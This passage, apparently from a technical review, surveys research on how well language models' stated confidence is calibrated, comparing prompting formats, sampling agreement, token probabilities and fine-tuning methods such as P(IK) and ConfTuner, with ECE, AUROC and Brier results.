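The fresh-session format is based on the observation that people often spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested a related effect in six open models. They placed the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, the models' probability estimates were 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and ECE was 0.179 worse. However, the models rated all four options of each multiple-choice question, three of which are wrong, so almost anything that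 lowers an overconfident model's estimates would improve ECE in this test.

Word scales need a rule for turning phrases into numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives each of ten phrases a range, from "No chance" for 0 to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%. Tian and colleagues took their values from a survey of 123 people. They also tried fitting the values to graded answers, so that "highly likely" counts as 0.70 if a model is right 70% of the time when it writes that phrase.

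A model can also hedge in ordinary sentences. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small separate model on human ratings to convert such sentences into numbers. They tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, and counted refusals as zero confidence. Claude Sonnet 4's ordinary wording had an AUROC of 0.616. Telling it to hedge when uncertain raised this to 0.818, while its numerical confidence reached only 0.492. GPT-5 did better with numbers, at 0.723, than with hedges, at 0.528. Hedges are also ambiguous. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

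### Several guesses lower ECE

In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared most of these formats on GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Token probabilities weren't available for many chat models, so the main baseline was the consistency of ten sampled replies to a prompt that didn't mention confidence. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, because comparing the wording directly would have rejected many correct answers.

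The table gives ChatGPT's results on SciQ. The last column is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Accuracy-coverage area |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten replies | 0.256 | 0.752 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.234 | 0.744 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.132 | 0.766 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.065 | 0.763 |
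| Answer first, probability second | 0.340 | 0.677 |
| Reasoning and answer first, probability second | 0.323 | 0.683 |
| Words, with values from the survey | 0.166 | 0.703 |
| Words, with values fitted to graded answers | 0.064 | 0.674 |

Asking for a confidence number made little difference by itself. Asking for four guesses cut ECE to about a quarter of the baseline, but the area under the accuracy-coverage curve hardly changed. This suggests that the extra guesses brought the confidence numbers closer to the model's real success rate without making them much more useful for identifying errors.

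Temperature scaling achieved much of the same improvement, reducing the ECE to 0.084 for the single guess and 0.051 for the four guesses. It reduced the ten-reply baseline's ECE only to 0.180, perhaps because ten identical replies give a confidence of exactly 100%, which temperature scaling cannot change.

GPT-4 followed the same pattern on SciQ, where four guesses lowered its ECE from the baseline's 0.219 to 0.056. The other models were less consistent. Claude 1's single guess had a worse ECE than its baseline, 0.265 against 0.216. With four guesses, Llama-2's ECE fell from 0.266 to 0.105, but its accuracy-coverage area also fell, from 0.707 to 0.648. Step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably improve ChatGPT's calibration on any of the three question sets.

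Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, found a similar pattern in five newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. On SimpleQA, they compared the one-step format with two steps, with three guesses, and with three guesses followed by a second step. Each alternative improved ECE, while accuracy and the ranking of the answers stayed about the same.

Their own measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, penalizes confident errors heavily. With confidence s, a correct answer scores s and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s), so an error at 99% confidence scores −3.6. Asking for three guesses gave the best score for all five models and raised Llama-3.3-70B from −2.97 to −0.25. But every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by giving every answer 0% confidence. By this measure, a user would have done better rejecting every answer than relying on the stated confidence.

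### Agreement among repeated answers

Xiong and colleagues (2023; conference version 2024) were more pessimistic about verbalised confidence. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B on eight question sets covering arithmetic, common sense, dates, counting, law and business ethics. With a basic one-step prompt, average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.513 to 0.627. Even GPT-4's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly better than chance.

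Among the other formats tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none did best in every case. The fresh session improved GPT-4 most consistently, while top-k did best for GPT-3.5. ECE again improved more than AUROC, partly because reasoning raised accuracy while stated confidence stayed high. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4 always stated 100% confidence.

Sampling consistency improved AUROC more. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question five times with step-by-step reasoning and measured how many replies agreed with the answer. The averages below cover five of the question sets.

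| GPT-3.5's confidence | Replies | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated after reasoning | 1 | 0.101 | 0.548 | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Stated with top-k | 1 | 0.196 | 0.585 | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement after reasoning | 5 | 0.063 | 0.927 | 0.187 | 0.730 |

The study's most striking result is the rise in AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K, but arithmetic suits this method unusually well. A slip in a calculation can lead to many different wrong numbers, so wrong answers seldom agree. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are all the same, which may be why AUROC rose only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. On professional law, it rose from 0.522 to 0.656.

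Generating five replies also takes about five times as much compute as generating one. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 replies and found that each additional one helped less than the one before.

They also measured agreement with each reply weighted by its verbalised confidence. Suppose three replies name Jefferson with confidences of 90%, 90% and 80%, and two name someone else with 60% and 50%. Plain agreement gives Jefferson 0.60. The weighted version divides Jefferson's total of 2.6 by the overall total of 3.7, which gives 0.70. With GPT-4 and top-k prompts, weighting improved AUROC on five of six question sets, but on GSM8K it lowered AUROC from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than chance. Another method used only the order in which each reply listed its guesses. It cut average ECE from 0.120 to 0.069 and left average AUROC almost unchanged.

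### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues conclude that verbalised confidence is usually better calibrated than confidence estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues conclude that verbalised confidence is too high and that sampling does better. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies made different comparisons.

The two studies differ most in their questions. Tian and colleagues asked for facts that fit in a few words, whereas many of Xiong and colleagues' questions need several steps of reasoning. This also changes what agreement between repeated answers means. Tian and colleagues' prompt for these answers asked only for a short guess, so their samples mainly show whether the model recalls the same fact each time. The model works through the problem again in each of Xiong and colleagues' samples, so a mistake in one attempt can show up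 as disagreement.

The two studies tested only some of the same models. Xiong and colleagues' results include GPT-3 and Vicuna, which had some of the worst scores, while Tian and colleagues tested only chat models trained with human feedback.

The measures differ too, so Tian and colleagues' squared ECE and accuracy-coverage area are not directly comparable with Xiong and colleagues' ECE and AUROC.

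The results are compatible where the comparisons are most alike. In the table for GPT-3.5, the top-k format has a slightly lower average ECE than agreement among five replies (0.178 against 0.187), which fits Tian and colleagues' findings, but agreement has the higher AUROC. A user who needs believable percentages might therefore choose top-k, while one who wants to find errors in arithmetic has good reason to sample several answers.

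Later studies suggest that agreement between replies doesn't outperform verbalised confidence on every task. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) compared the two methods on 99 trivia questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, one-step verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.937, and agreement with three further replies had an AUROC of 0.790. For DeepSeek Flash, the figures were 0.956 and 0.765. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further replies repeated the mistake, so agreement gave these wrong answers full confidence. Three replies also allow only four possible confidence values, which produces many ties. With so few errors, however, the exact AUROCs are unreliable.

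Meyer and colleagues also checked every apparent error by hand and found that the automatic grading had marked four of DeepSeek's correct answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong. These grading mistakes matter a great deal in a test with fewer than ten real errors, because a correct answer given with 95% confidence looks like serious overconfidence when it is marked wrong.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking in small Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. On 842 factual and mathematical questions, they compared agreement among ten replies with confidence on a word scale. Agreement had a worse ECE (0.068 against 0.033) but twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The word scale's low ECE came from adjusted confidences that, like System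 A's, stayed close to the overall success rate, here 28%, and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### High, round numbers

The models that Xiong and colleagues tested usually gave percentages between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Newer models still do this. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave its most common number, 95, in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those.

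Dai and Wang then changed the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five, although only about one in five whole numbers in that range is. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' replies mostly stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range, and their confidence became less informative. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's replies were well outside the permitted range.

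Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than the usual 0 to 100. Dai and Wang measured this with metacognitive efficiency, a ratio from psychology that shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to performance on the task. Higher is better, and 0 means that confidence carries no information. The shorter scale raised the ratio by 0.03 to 0.08 in all seven models they tested, including an older Llama model. For GPT-5.2, the ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and the gain was the same with two other wordings of the prompt.

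### How much the wording matters

Small changes in wording have modest effects on strong models. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 in two nearly identical ways on 100 questions, and reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two sets of numbers. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request to rate it, in one case asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, which was enough to move between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 80%. A system that accepts only answers above that threshold would have treated those answers differently.

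Verbalised confidence seems to depend more on how the prompt asks for confidence than on how it asks for an answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score for verbalised confidence of 0.986 when the answer request changes and 0.913 when the confidence request changes. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases.

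Changing the whole format can have a much larger effect. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small models for a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a decision to answer or pass. Before the experiment, they set 0.60 as the minimum correlation for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and phrases, 0.247 between phrases and decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and decisions.

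The models' decisions to answer or pass show that this isn't just a matter of scale. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should answer, but when the models stated a confidence of 90 or more, they passed 26.8% of the time. Almost nine in ten of the stated numbers were 90 or more, which leaves little variation for the other formats to correlate with. The result may also not hold for much larger models.

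### Where researchers read the token probability

Other studies compare how well calibrated verbalised confidence and token probability are. In May 2026, Kim and Kang showed that the result can depend on the text that comes before the answer when researchers measure its token probability, a detail that papers often leave out.

Kim and Kang tested answers produced by Tian and colleagues' one-step prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence together. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer. The answers had a much higher average token probability after the original prompt than after the bare question.

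The prompt used to measure token probability can reverse its comparison with verbalised confidence. Suppose a model's verbalised confidence has an ECE of 0.40, and its token probability has an ECE of 0.25 after the bare question but 0.50 after the original prompt. Token probability looks better by 0.15 with the bare question, and verbalised confidence looks better by 0.10 with the original prompt, although the model's answers and stated confidences are the same in both comparisons.

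In the real data, the gap in ECE between the two kinds of confidence averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the prompt moved it by 0.287 on average. For AUROC, the gap averaged 0.145 and moved by 0.189 on average. Under each measure, changing the prompt reversed which kind of confidence did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only cases where the difference was statistically clear both before and after the change.

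Token probability consistently ranked the answers better with the original prompt. Its average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, above verbalised confidence at 0.702. ECE improved in some cases and worsened in others, so its average barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308. The original prompt gives much higher probabilities, so it tended to improve calibration when a model was right more than half the time and never did when the model was right less than half the time.

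Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short answer, even without a request for confidence. One likely reason is that a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so "Thomas Jefferson" on its own is an improbable reply even if the model reliably names Jefferson. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. The bare prompt in those tests already asked for a single letter, and the AUROC gap moved by only 0.043 on average, never changing which method had the higher AUROC.

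A claim that one kind of confidence is better calibrated therefore applies to the protocol used to test it. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompt, the grading rule, how token probabilities are combined, and both ECE and a ranking measure. If a system uses token probability to decide whether to show its answer, they advise measuring that probability under the same prompt that produced the answer.

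### What prompting alone cannot explain

A prompting experiment keeps the model fixed and changes the prompt. It can show what confidence the model outputs and how that depends on the prompt, but not why the model outputs it.

The clusters at 95% and 100% have several possible explanations. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people write about confidence. Dai and Wang point to how often particular numbers appear in the training text. A model might also round a more precise internal estimate. All three would produce multiples of five, even on an unusual scale.

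Models' higher confidence in their own answers is just as hard to interpret. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence to answers placed in the model's own turn, and called this an "ownership bias". Kim and Kang inserted answers into the reply without saying who had written them, and let the model write only the probability. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer a probability 4.4 percentage points higher than another model's wrong answer. The model may have favoured its own answer because it found that answer the most plausible, without any bias about authorship.

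Kim and Kang's models also gave the correct reference answer a confidence only 5.6 points higher than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and gave both answers the same number in 46% of pairs. Their stated confidence may have depended mostly on the question, or they may have been unable to tell which answer was right. Choosing between such explanations requires changing what the model learns or measuring its internal activations.

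## Experiments that fine-tune models on their own graded answers

In fine-tuning experiments, researchers give the model questions with known answers, grade its replies, use the grades to set a target confidence for each reply, and train the model to produce those targets. They then test it on new questions, including some of a different kind, because users will ask questions unlike those in the training set.

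Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but free-form answers need a judge. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare each answer with the reference answer. On five subjects, a LLaMA-2 model's accuracy under these grades differed from its accuracy under human grades by 8.7 percentage points on average. The difference was 4.5 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 16.8 with a program that only checked whether the reply contained the reference answer. Any grading mistakes end up in the training targets, so the model learns from them too.

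### Choosing the target

Suppose a model gets 30% of two-digit multiplications right. Asked for 10 × 10 ten times, it answers 100 every time. For 48 × 73, it answers 3,404 in eight of ten tries and the correct 3,504 in one. The table shows four targets that researchers could assign to its usual answers.

| Target | "100" for 10 × 10 | "3,404" for 48 × 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on this type of question | 0.3 | 0.3 |
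| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Share of repeated answers that are correct | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of repeated answers that agree | 1 | 0.8 |

Lin and colleagues used the model's accuracy on each question type as the target, which can't teach it to distinguish between answers to questions of the same type. Labelling each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong can still teach a model intermediate confidences, because training averages the labels. Suppose the model can't tell ten answers apart, and seven of them are right. If the loss (the penalty that training reduces) is a proper scoring rule, a confidence of 0.7 minimises the total loss over the ten answers. If the model can tell the right answers from the wrong ones, the same labels push its confidence towards 1 for the right answers and 0 for the wrong ones. These labels also need only one answer per question.

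Kadavath and colleagues used the share of correct answers as the training target for P(IK). This target is less noisy than a single grade, but it requires many answers per question.

Training on agreement among a model's replies needs no answer key, but it gives a repeated mistake a high confidence target. Hedna and colleagues usually use an adjusted form of P(True) as the target, which doesn't need an answer key either. When they replaced it with agreement among ten replies and kept everything else the same, Llama 3.2-3B learned the overconfidence of its target, and its ECE was 0.432, compared with 0.170 without any training. Even with the usual target, AUROC fell in three of their four models.

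Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, computed P(True) for answers from Google's Gemini 1.0, corrected it with isotonic regression on 2,000 graded trivia answers, and converted the results into phrases such as "highly unlikely". They then trained the model on its own answers with these phrases attached, and its phrases were well calibrated on new trivia questions. The approach works only if P(True) is already informative. On TruthfulQA, P(True) remained too inaccurate even after the correction, so they left those questions out of the training.

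### GPT-3 and arithmetic

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. They divided the questions into types by operation, number of digits and number format, and took 100 questions of each type, about 10,000 in all. They stopped training after about 2,700 examples, because further training made the model fit the labels better but did not improve its confidence in individual answers.

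One test set, Multiply-divide, contains harder questions with one correct answer, such as the remainder when 515 is divided by 8. The other, Multi-answer, contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65% on Multi-answer but only 21% on the training questions, so good calibration required much higher confidence than was usual in its training examples.

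The table gives the results, with all scores multiplied by 100. The last row uses the single value that had the best Brier score on the training questions.

| Source of confidence | Brier, Multi-answer | ECE, Multi-answer | Brier, Multiply-divide | ECE, Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, after training | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
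| Token probability, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On Multi-answer, verbalised confidence was clearly the best method. On Multiply-divide, it had the worst Brier score and the worst ECE, though its Brier score was almost level with that of the constant. The constant's ECE is the difference in accuracy between the training and test questions, and the ECE of GPT-3's verbalised confidence was more than twice as large. The token probability, which needed no training, had the best Brier score on Multiply-divide.

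The result also depended on which questions GPT-3 saw in training. When Lin and colleagues trained it on Multiply-divide instead, its percentages had an ECE of 40.7 on Multi-answer, slightly worse than the 39.5 from giving every answer the same confidence. GPT-3 had done so badly on multiplication and division that almost none of the training labels were above 50%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the trained model could only write percentages that had appeared in its training data.

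A model could do fairly well on such tests by learning that questions with large numbers are hard. To check for this, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They compared it with a version of GPT-3 trained to give one of five confidence levels instead of a percentage. On Multiply-divide, GPT-3 had a lower (better) Brier score than the simple model, 12.7 against 17.7, so it had learned more than these cues. On Multi-answer, the Brier scores were nearly equal (29.0 and 29.7), although GPT-3 had a lower ECE (24.0 against 31.2). Since the labels were averages over question types, the experiment gives little evidence that GPT-3 was judging individual answers.

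The five levels had arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam". These names worked slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest", so GPT-3 wasn't relying on what such words normally mean.

Fine-tuning may not have been essential either. With 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no training, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version, at least when Lin and colleagues averaged its five most probable confidence tokens. Because 50 examples cover only a small part of the range of questions, Lin and colleagues think GPT-3 already had internal features related to correctness, and that the examples helped it connect them to the confidence it wrote.

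### P(True) and P(IK) on new kinds of question

Kadavath and colleagues also found that putting twenty graded examples in the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated, though it improved AUROC less. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school mathematics and programming. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped with short answers, but less with code and worked solutions. The largest model's answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

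P(IK), the estimate the model makes before it answers, transferred only partly to new kinds of question. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model after Kadavath and colleagues trained it on trivia alone, and after they added arithmetic, missing-word questions and Python functions. GSM8K was in neither training set. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model answered correctly in more than half of 30 samples from the rest.

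| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four sets | Brier, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Discrimination transferred better than calibration. The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On the missing-word questions, its P(IK) was low for almost every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. Training on more datasets helped with GSM8K but also turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

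P(IK) changed sensibly with information in the prompt, although the model had been trained only on questions without added context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On GSM8K problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints copied from other problems lowered it.

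These results could still reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models of similar ability, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on trivia questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's average was 0.409 on the first set and 0.477 on the second. Each model's P(IK) therefore carries some information about that particular model, but the difference is only about 6 percentage points.

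### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways to train on right-or-wrong labels. The first trains a probe. The second adds LoRA, so that training can also change the activations the probe reads. The third keeps LoRA but replaces the probe with a yes-or-no prompt.

They drew about 20,000 training questions from 16 public datasets and set aside 2,000 for temperature scaling. The models were LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B, and a chat version of each. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and with the answer options removed.

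On multiple-choice questions, a probe was enough to beat the methods that use no training. Without the answer options, good results required training that changed the model, and LoRA with the prompt did best. Among the untrained methods, verbalised confidence ranked the answers about as well as the weaker trained methods but was badly calibrated, even after temperature scaling. Agreement among ten replies could be well calibrated but ranked the answers poorly, although Xiong and colleagues had found it very effective on arithmetic problems. More capable models didn't close the gap with the trained methods. The best untrained prompting result, from a comparison that included LLaMA-3, had a much lower AUROC than the worst trained model.

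Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers gave most of the benefit of using 20,000, and the gains shrank after about 5,000. This matters most in fields such as medicine, where only an expert can grade the answers.

Training a model to judge answers can also change how it writes them. Kapoor and colleagues limited this with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Let p be the original model's probabilities for the next token, q the trained model's, and m the average of the two. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

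½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m),

where each sum runs over all possible tokens. It is 0 when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 29.9% without the penalty and 10.8% with it. AUROC hardly moved, from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the penalty improved the values of the confidences much more than their order.

The trained confidence generalized well to several new kinds of question. Results on social science were similar to those in other subjects, although the training data contained almost none of it. LoRA with the prompt also transferred from multiple-choice questions to questions without options, where it outperformed a probe trained on such questions. On questions that have no known answer, the trained models gave lower confidence than the untrained method did.

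Programming was a harder test because the training data contained no code. Using 62 easy problems from the website LeetCode, Kapoor and colleagues compared a model trained with LoRA and the prompt to an untrained model given the same true-or-false question.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
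| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |

AUROC rose in all three models, but ECE got worse in two of them. As with P(IK), the confidence ranking transferred better than the confidence values. The AUROC for LLaMA-2 is very uncertain, however, because the model solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%).

### Judging another model's answers

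A trained model might recognise topics on which it often fails, or it might check whether the answer fits the question. To distinguish these explanations, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original labels. The labels then depended on the question but not on the answer shown. Training on this data did about as well as a probe, so topic and difficulty explain a good part of the result. It did much worse than training on the real answers, so the answer's content also matters.

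One model can judge another model's answers. Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did. A classifier trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) did about as well as a probe on the model's own activations. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned confidence is probably not specific to one model.

This seems to conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but P(IK) is computed from the question alone, so it depends on predicting what the model will say. Mistral was given LLaMA-2's answer and could compare it with what it had learned, and a more capable judge can spot mistakes that the original model can't. The two models in the P(IK) experiment were also about equally capable, so neither had that advantage.

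A good AUROC after fine-tuning doesn't show that a model has special access to its own uncertainty, so it isn't enough to support a claim about self-knowledge. The source of the judgement may not matter much to users.

### Whether people use the numbers

Few calibration studies test model confidences on people. Kapoor and colleagues recruited 181 participants, about 20 for each version of the experiment, to answer 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions each. In the versions that tested confidence, participants saw an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct and a confidence that came from prompting the model without training, from the trained model, or from a random number generator.

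When shown the trained confidence, participants accepted the model's answer more often if the number was high. They largely ignored the random numbers. The untrained prompt gave similar confidences to most answers, so they gave participants little basis for deciding which to accept. One participant wrote that a confidence below 50% "made me very skeptical".

Better confidence scores did not clearly lead to better answers overall. Average accuracy was about the same in all the versions that showed a confidence score, and the main improvement was among the weakest participants. The experiment told participants after each question whether they were right, so they could quickly learn whether to trust the scores. Most chatbot users get no such feedback and could easily take random percentages seriously.

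### A loss function for written numbers

Training a model to write a good percentage is harder than training the probability it assigns to "yes", because the ordinary loss treats numbers as unrelated words. If the target is "80", the loss depends only on the probability of the token "80", so moving the remaining probability from "5" to "79" doesn't reduce it.

With this loss, right-or-wrong labels can also make the model overstate its confidence. Suppose the training text has "100" after each right answer and "0" after each wrong one. For a group of answers that are right 70% of the time, the model learns to give "100" a probability of 0.7 and "0" a probability of 0.3. If it then writes the more probable token, it states 100% confidence for every answer in the group.

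Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, solve both problems with what they call a tokenised Brier score. The model writes its answer and then a number from 0 to 100. Let qᵢ be the probability of the number i, rescaled so that the 101 probabilities add up to 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

ℓ(q, y) = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)².

This loss is the average Brier score over the numbers the model could write, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. Suppose an answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "20" a probability of 0.4. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.502. If all the probability were on "20", the loss would be 0.04.

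To see which number the loss favours, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. By the algebra that makes the ordinary Brier score proper, the expected loss is

Σ qᵢ × (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can't affect the last term. The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from p, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the closest number. If p is 0.667, the best output puts all the probability on "67". Spreading the probability over several numbers is worse even if their average is right. When p is 0.7, an even split between "50" and "90" has an expected loss 0.04 higher than always writing "70". The loss therefore pushes the model toward writing one accurate number, and researchers don't have to supply a target percentage. The proof doesn't guarantee that training on a limited set of answers will reach this best output.

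Li and colleagues trained three models with LoRA on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B used the full scale from 0 to 100, while Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B used 0 to 9. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after training. Only the HotpotQA column covers the same kind of question as the training set.

| Model and measure | HotpotQA | GSM8K | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
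|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ECE | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.38 → 0.20 |
| Qwen, ECE | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.48 → 0.35 |
| Ministral, ECE | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.29 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.57 → 0.27 |
| Llama, AUROC | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Qwen, AUROC | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.62 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
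| Ministral, AUROC | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.51 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.74 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.69 |

Both measures improved in almost every case, but by very different amounts. Qwen was still badly overconfident on HotpotQA, and Ministral's confidence on StrategyQA still carried almost no information about whether its answers were correct. Other methods sometimes did better. For example, averaging three sets of guesses gave Qwen an ECE of 0.12 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.18 after ConfTuner.

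Before ConfTuner training, Llama's P(True) already ranked its answers about as well as the percentages it wrote after training. Averaged over the five question sets, AUROC was 0.669 for P(True) and 0.674 for the trained percentages, and on TriviaQA P(True) ranked answers better, at 0.775 against 0.682. But P(True) had an average ECE of 0.343, against 0.108 for the trained percentages. This suggests that ConfTuner mainly taught the model to express information it already had as realistic percentages.

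Where the model states its confidence also matters. When the trained Llama had to write its confidence before its answer, average AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643 and ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177. Chaudhry and colleagues also got the best calibration by placing the phrase after the answer, where the model can take its answer into account.

Li and colleagues also tried a penalty for drift. Without the penalty, Llama sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.072 rather than 0.041. The penalty made ECE worse for Qwen and Ministral, so the large benefit that Kapoor and colleagues found doesn't hold for every model and training method.

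### A training set without low confidence

An April 2026 experiment shows how a reasonable choice of training data can ruin the result. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, under a plan registered before the first evaluation that defined what would count as success and when to stop.

The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Its target confidence for each question depended on how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper calls this self-consistency, but the method counts correct answers rather than matching ones, so it needs an answer key. The plan included only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false statements.

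The experiment failed. On 1,000 new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Most of the remaining targets were 95%, so the model could reduce its loss by writing 95% regardless of the question.

The author then restored the other 893 questions and trained again, which was not in the registered plan. This time AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with the targets shuffled reached only 0.501, so the improvement required matching each target to the right question and reflected more than practice at writing percentages.

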